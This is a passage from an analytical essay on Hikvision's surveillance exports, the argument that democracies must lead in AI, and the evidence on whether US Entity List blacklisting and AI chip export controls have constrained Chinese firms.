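Hikvision's customers include public bodies in democracies, which makes the company an awkward symbol of an autocratic camp. US federal agencies could buy Hikvision products until the government banned them from doing so in 2019. Mazzocco notes that even after the ban, some US companies unknowingly sold relabelled Chinese cameras to federal agencies. Peterson and Hoffman cite research showing that democracies across Europe and Latin America have adopted Chinese surveillance technology.

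How a democracy uses the equipment depends heavily on its laws. In 2017 Huawei gave the French city of Valenciennes 240 cameras capable of facial recognition. French law bans real-time facial recognition, so the city does not use all the cameras' capabilities. This fits the export data, in which strong democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI showed no decline in election quality.

But a government can change the law while the cameras are still in use. After Myanmar's army took power again, it removed legal protections against surveillance and searches without a warrant. The capital, Naypyidaw, already had 335 Huawei cameras, and the authorities use the system to find people on a wanted list. Mozur compared a camera network to an "operating system", which a government can keep upgrading once it is in place. This risk is the best argument for a fragile democracy to be cautious about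 cheap Chinese cameras, and it applies equally to cheap cameras from anywhere else.

Companies from democracies have supplied repressive governments. Peterson and Hoffman cite Amesys, a French company whose technology Muammar Gaddafi's security agents used to spy on journalists' communications in Libya. Authorities in Bahrain probably used equipment from the German company Trovicor to intercept activists' messages. American technology still reaches China's surveillance system, according to a report by Democrats in the US Congress described in Biometric Update's *Report finds US technology still flowing into China's surveillance system*.

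At the event with Mazzocco, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said that measures aimed only at Chinese companies look political and carry less weight abroad than rules against the abuse of surveillance technology from any country. There is a case for checking Chinese companies more closely, because China has more companies that developed their products for a repressive police force, but nationality alone is a poor test of whether a sale is dangerous.

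### Must democracies therefore lead in AI?

Even if Chinese surveillance exports do harm, it doesn't follow that democracies can prevent that harm by building the most capable AI. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes this objection to Anthropic's paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding shares the concern about surveillance but says it is "a big leap" to go from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression around the world. He compares this to the old belief that the internet would make countries democratic, which also assumed that a technology brings a political system with it. He quotes two scholars of internet governance who expect Chinese infrastructure to make little difference to governments that have not already embraced authoritarianism.

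The export data support Ding on strong democracies. They can't show whether Chinese technology pushes weak democracies towards authoritarian rule, because the economists average them together with autocracies.

Hikvision's success abroad also owes more to price and scale than to having the most advanced AI. An American lead in language models would not by itself give a poor city a cheaper camera. Anthropic partly anticipates this point by treating worldwide distribution as a separate front in the competition and warning that China could win there with cheap, "good enough" products. The link between cameras and advanced models is also getting stronger, because some of Hikvision's cameras now run large AI models. A lead in AI could therefore affect how powerful the next generation of surveillance systems is, but it would do little about the cameras already on the streets.

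Talk of a race could weaken privacy at home. Drawing on Yang's research on police data, Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) suggested that overly strong data protection could "starve fledgling AI companies of the data they need". Mazzocco drew the opposite lesson from the same research and warned against a "race to the bottom" on data protection in the name of competing with China. Mazzocco's argument is more convincing, because the Chinese companies' advantage came from police video. A democracy that wanted to match it would have to film its own streets on a similar scale and share the footage with companies.

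People who believe in the contest do not have to accept that trade. NSCAI's *Upholding Democratic Values* urged "special caution" about the risks to constitutional rights when police use technologies such as facial recognition. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* quotes Amodei as writing that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". The Decoder also reports that Anthropic's critics respond by pointing to its partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company that helps US immigration authorities track migrants.

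Noam Yuchtman and his co-authors on the export study do not call for a race. In 2022, Yuchtman said that restrictions on AI trade with China did not follow naturally from their work. In 2024, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman did call for tighter regulation of the trade, but on different grounds from Anthropic's. They compared AI trained on data from political repression to goods made with child labour, and the loss of civil liberties in importing countries to pollution. Rules based on those comparisons could cover Hikvision because of how it developed its products and who uses them, and could cover a French or American supplier for the same reasons.

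## Did blacklisting Hikvision work, and what does that say about export controls on AI?

Hikvision is much larger today than when the United States blacklisted it in October 2019, and American chips continued to appear in its products. The listing may have raised the company's costs, but it didn't cripple Hikvision or cut it off from US technology. There is no good evidence that the listing protected anyone in Xinjiang. US limits on advanced AI chips may still work, because those chips are much harder to replace than camera parts.

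### How the listing works

The blacklist is the Entity List, a US Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added 28 organisations, of which 20 were police bodies in Xinjiang and eight were technology companies, including Hikvision.

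Suppose an American company wants to sell Hikvision a chip that processes video.

1. **The chip.** The seller checks whether US export rules cover it. They cover anything shipped from the United States and any US-made chip already abroad, for example in a warehouse in Singapore. They cover only some chips made in other countries.
2. **The buyer.** The seller needs a licence if Hikvision is the purchaser, an intermediary, the final recipient or the user. Selling to a distributor that will pass the chip on to Hikvision therefore requires one too.
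3. **The application.** The seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the list. None of the usual exceptions to licensing apply.
4. **The decision.** Officials start from a "presumption of denial", which means that they refuse unless there is a strong reason not to. They consider a few items case by case, such as protection against chemical weapons.

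The law firm WSGR stressed that the licence requirement depends on whether a listed company is involved, not on how sensitive the product is. Even a bug fix for software that Hikvision already owns can need a licence. A seller that needs a licence to ship an ordinary chip to Hikvision could ship the same chip to an unlisted camera maker without one. The system therefore depends on sellers knowing where their chips will end up.

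A listing also covers only the organisations it names, which is why the United States had to list Hikvision's five Xinjiang subsidiaries separately in 2023. A rule issued in September 2025 was meant to close this gap by automatically restricting any company at least 50% owned by listed organisations, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. According to Kharon, a company that sells sanctions data, the US Treasury secretary had linked the delay to talks on a wider deal with China. For now, an unlisted Hikvision subsidiary can buy American parts for itself, but not on Hikvision's behalf.

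### Other restrictions on Hikvision

The Entity List is the only measure in this table that limits what Hikvision can buy, though it is often confused with other measures against the company.

| Measure | Date | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | 2019 | Sales of US goods, software and technology to Hikvision without a licence |
| US procurement ban | 2019 | Purchases of Hikvision equipment by federal agencies |
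| US investment ban | 2021 | Purchases of Hikvision shares by Americans |
| US telecoms ban | 2022 | Imports of new Hikvision models |
| Canadian closure order | 2025 | Hikvision's business operations in Canada |

The telecoms ban has grown the most. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, announced on 26 June 2026 that it would block more equipment from the Chinese manufacturers covered by its 2022 ban, according to AsiaOne's *US bans imports of more Chinese technology goods* (2026). *US expands ban on Chinese telecom equipment imports* (Mullick, 2026) reports that the extension covers older Hikvision products. Hikvision has gone to court to argue that the FCC can't withdraw approvals it has already given, but the judges "did not seem persuaded", according to Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials*.

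Since 13 October 2026 the FCC has also barred devices of any brand if they contain smart components made by the companies it considers a security threat. The first two products it blocked used chips from a Huawei subsidiary (Smalley 2026, *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*). The rule could matter for Hikvision too, because relabelled Chinese cameras reached even federal agencies after the procurement ban.

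The procurement and telecoms bans take away Hikvision's customers, while the Entity List takes away its suppliers. Any fall in the company's American sales is therefore weak evidence that the Entity List worked.

### What the listing was meant to achieve

People disagree about whether the Entity List worked, partly because they disagree about what it was for. Officially, the Bureau wanted only to stop American products from being used in activities contrary to US foreign policy, in this case the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. A government can reasonably want to keep its companies out of such abuses even if the abuses continue without them.

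Others hoped the listing would reduce the repression itself, or suspected that its real purpose was to slow China's AI industry. William Carter and William Crumpler addressed this suspicion in CSIS's *Understanding the Entities Listing in the Context of U.S.-China AI Competition*, published soon after the announcement. They concluded that the listing was "about Xinjiang first and foremost", but accepted that it also fitted the Trump administration's wider aim of protecting US interests in AI.

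The list suggests that the United States wanted to do more than hold back Chinese AI. It included 20 police bodies in Xinjiang, which do not compete with American AI companies, so there would have been little reason to list them for that purpose alone. But the eight companies on the list included several of China's leading AI firms, and the announcement came during a trade war, so the motives were probably mixed.

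### American parts in Hikvision's products

Carter and Crumpler expected Hikvision to suffer more than software companies such as Megvii, because its cameras and servers relied on specialised American components. They also noted that Hikvision had already begun to stockpile parts and look for other suppliers.

The China Project reported in 2023 that Hikvision's products still contained Nvidia chips after the listing, including the Hainan system with Uyghur detection. The listing clearly failed if its aim was to keep US technology out of such systems.

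Hikvision's access to Nvidia chips does not prove that anyone broke the law. Hikvision could have bought the chips before October 2019 or through a distributor that hid the real customer. Some sales may have been legal, since Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan and the US rules cover only some foreign-made products. The United States has attached stricter terms for foreign-made goods to some listings, but not to Hikvision's 2019 entry.

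Hikvision could also replace many American parts. Carter and Crumpler thought China would struggle to replace advanced chips. At the time, China produced only 16% of the semiconductors it used, and they expected it to need at least ten years to catch up with the United States. But a camera does not need the most advanced chip, so Hikvision could find substitutes long before China caught up.

Other Chinese companies on US export lists adapted in a similar way. A Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Crosignani and colleagues found that they replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese and other foreign ones. The American suppliers lost profits, jobs and stock market value. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), a paper from the US research organisation MITRE, cites the study.

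### Did Hikvision shrink?

Hikvision's annual reports show that its revenue rose from 49.8 billion yuan in 2018, the last full year before the US put it on the Entity List, to 81.4 billion in 2021 and 92.5 billion in 2025. Growth slowed sharply after 2021, but by then the company also faced the American telecoms ban, a slump in Chinese property and local governments short of money. The slowdown therefore can't be attributed to the Entity List.

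Hikvision's profit grew much less than its revenue, from 11.4 billion yuan in 2018 to 14.2 billion in 2025. Profit was about 23% of revenue before the listing and only 15% in 2025. Having to redesign products around new parts may be one reason, but the same slowdown in China could also have lowered this share.

MITRE's results for other companies look very different. Albertson and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in listed firms with the change in similar unlisted firms. They estimated that a listing cut revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36% on average over five years. The losses grew over time, with revenue down 35% after one year and 82% after five.

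These percentages may be somewhat too high. The study measures revenue and employment in logarithms, where a change of 0.58 is not a change of 58%. If the percentages are unconverted logarithmic estimates, the actual average falls would be about 44% for revenue and 28% for employment, which are still very large losses.

The paper suggests three ways in which losing suppliers could reduce sales. Without American parts, a company may make worse products or too few of them. Customers may also see the listing as a warning and go elsewhere. Revenue fell fastest among electronics and computer firms, which fits Carter and Crumpler's expectation that hardware makers would suffer most.

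But the results can't simply be applied to Hikvision. Of 1,227 blacklisted Chinese firms, only 149 had enough financial data for the study. Before they were blacklisted, these firms had average revenue of about 700 million yuan and 637 employees. Hikvision's 2018 revenue was about 70 times that average. Hikvision was almost certainly not in the sample, because one firm of that size would have made the spread of revenues much wider than the study reports.

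A simple calculation also shows that the average fits Hikvision poorly. If the listing had cut the company's revenue by 58%, its 2025 revenue would otherwise have been about 220 billion yuan, more than four times the 2018 figure. That is hard to believe for a company that was already the largest in its industry worldwide. A small firm may depend on one American chip and have no money to redesign its product, whereas Hikvision had thousands of engineers, a large stockpile and the state as its controlling shareholder.

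The sample also leaves out firms that stopped reporting within three years. The study found no significant change in listed firms' solvency, but its data can't show how many other firms went out of business.

### Did listed companies innovate less?

Hikvision's spending on research and development rose from about 4.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 11.8 billion in 2025, so the listing did not stop it from investing in new technology. It is harder to say whether Hikvision would have invented more without the listing, and studies of other companies seem to contradict one another.

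*Technological Decoupling*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found that blacklisting modestly reduced firms' patenting. It compared firms blacklisted between 2013 and 2019 with firms that had similar patent records but were not blacklisted. The blacklisted firms applied for 9.9% fewer patents than they otherwise would have, or 14.0% fewer after adjusting for quality, as measured by citations from later patents.

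The whole decline in patenting came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. These partnerships shrank after the listing, while listed firms as a group worked more with inventors in advanced Asian economies. Firms without American partners did not patent less, and some results suggest they patented more. Companies with the largest patent collections were also partly protected, although their international patents fell as much as other firms'. Hikvision probably belongs to this group, given its research budget.

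Other researchers have found that listings increase innovation. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that listed firms' research spending rose relative to the size of the firm, though their patents hardly changed. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, offer a convincing explanation for such results. They found no significant change in research spending itself, but the firms' total assets fell by about 6%. If a firm spends 5 million yuan on research and its assets fall from 100 million to 94 million, its research spending rises from 5% to 5.3% of assets, although it does no more research.

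The fall in assets is uncertain because it disappeared when Hayakawa and Yang used a second statistical method. But neither method showed a rise in research spending.

Hayakawa and Yang found that the United States was more likely to list productive firms with large government subsidies. Such firms might have increased their research even without being listed. Hayakawa and Yang therefore compared them with similar unlisted firms, which Hu and colleagues did not do. Some other studies that found more innovation relied mostly on listings from before 2018, when the United States used the list much less.

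Hayakawa and Yang's sample is also the closest to Hikvision, because it covers manufacturing and technology companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges, where Hikvision's shares trade. Government subsidies to these companies rose by about 23% after they were blacklisted. The increase went to firms that faced a presumption of denial, as Hikvision does. Chinese taxpayers may therefore have paid part of the cost of the blacklisting. But the study follows firms for only about a year after blacklisting, so it can't show what happens once stockpiles run out.

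The better studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Listed companies kept spending on research, but many lost American partners, and those that had relied on such partners produced fewer patents. That is a small success for a policy of slowing Chinese technology.

### Did surveillance in Xinjiang fall?

These studies measure revenue, jobs, research spending and patents, but not repression, such as how many people the police watch or detain. A listing could halve a company's sales while its cameras in mosques stay in place.

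The listing could have protected Uyghurs only if it made surveillance equipment scarce, worse or much more expensive, and if the police responded by watching or detaining fewer people. The first condition is doubtful because Hikvision found other parts and police could buy from other Chinese suppliers. The second is doubtful because officials in Xinjiang also relied on checkpoints, phone searches and data entered by hand.

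The best evidence that the listing had an effect is that Hikvision ended its five Xinjiang contracts in December 2024. But that was more than five years after the listing, and Hikvision may have ended them because local governments were paying late. The Hainan contract also suggests that the listing had not changed Hikvision's behaviour by the end of 2022.

Even a clear fall in surveillance or detention after 2019 would be hard to attribute to the blacklisting. The UN's findings on ill-treatment in the detention centres cover 2017 to 2019, so the worst period may have been ending anyway. The United States also listed Xinjiang's police and several of their main suppliers on the same day, leaving no similar group of unlisted suppliers in the region for comparison.

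### How chip controls differ

Since October 2022 the United States has also restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making tools to all buyers in China. These controls don't cover the ordinary chips that most cameras need. The Entity List restricts sales to named companies, so it can stop Hikvision from buying even a cheap American chip, but it doesn't restrict sales to unlisted rivals.

A country-wide control on advanced AI chips is harder to evade by setting up a new company or buying through a subsidiary, because the new buyer faces the same limit. These chips are also much harder to replace than camera parts. A camera maker can choose from many adequate chips, while a company that trains the most capable AI models needs thousands of advanced ones, which very few firms can make. Hikvision's success in replacing camera parts is therefore poor evidence that Chinese AI companies can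 easily replace Nvidia's best chips. Albertson and colleagues also warn that their findings on the Entity List do not cover controls on particular products.

Export controls on AI chips share some of the weaknesses of the Hikvision blacklisting. Companies can stockpile advanced chips before a control takes effect or buy them through intermediaries. They can also rent computing power from a data centre in another country, which lets them use the chips without importing them. The US government tried to prevent this in November 2026 with a rule described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Renting is of little use to a company that needs a physical chip inside each camera, but it could help one that wants to train a large model for analysing video.

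The two policies also overlap more than they used to. In January 2026 the United States began to consider sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The easier terms don't apply to companies on the Entity List, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explained in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). An unlisted Chinese company may now get a licence for chips that Hikvision can't have.

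The Entity List may constrain Hikvision more in future than it did in 2019, because training the large AI models in its newer products takes far more computing power than running an ordinary camera. How much this matters depends on whether Hikvision can train them on Chinese chips or rent the computing power it needs.

Another option is to control technology by what it does. In July 2024 the Bureau proposed requiring licences for exports of facial-recognition systems designed for mass surveillance. Such a rule would serve the human rights aim better than a list of names, because it could stop an American company from supplying any abusive police force, even one not on the list. But it would do little about Hikvision, which develops its own recognition software in China.
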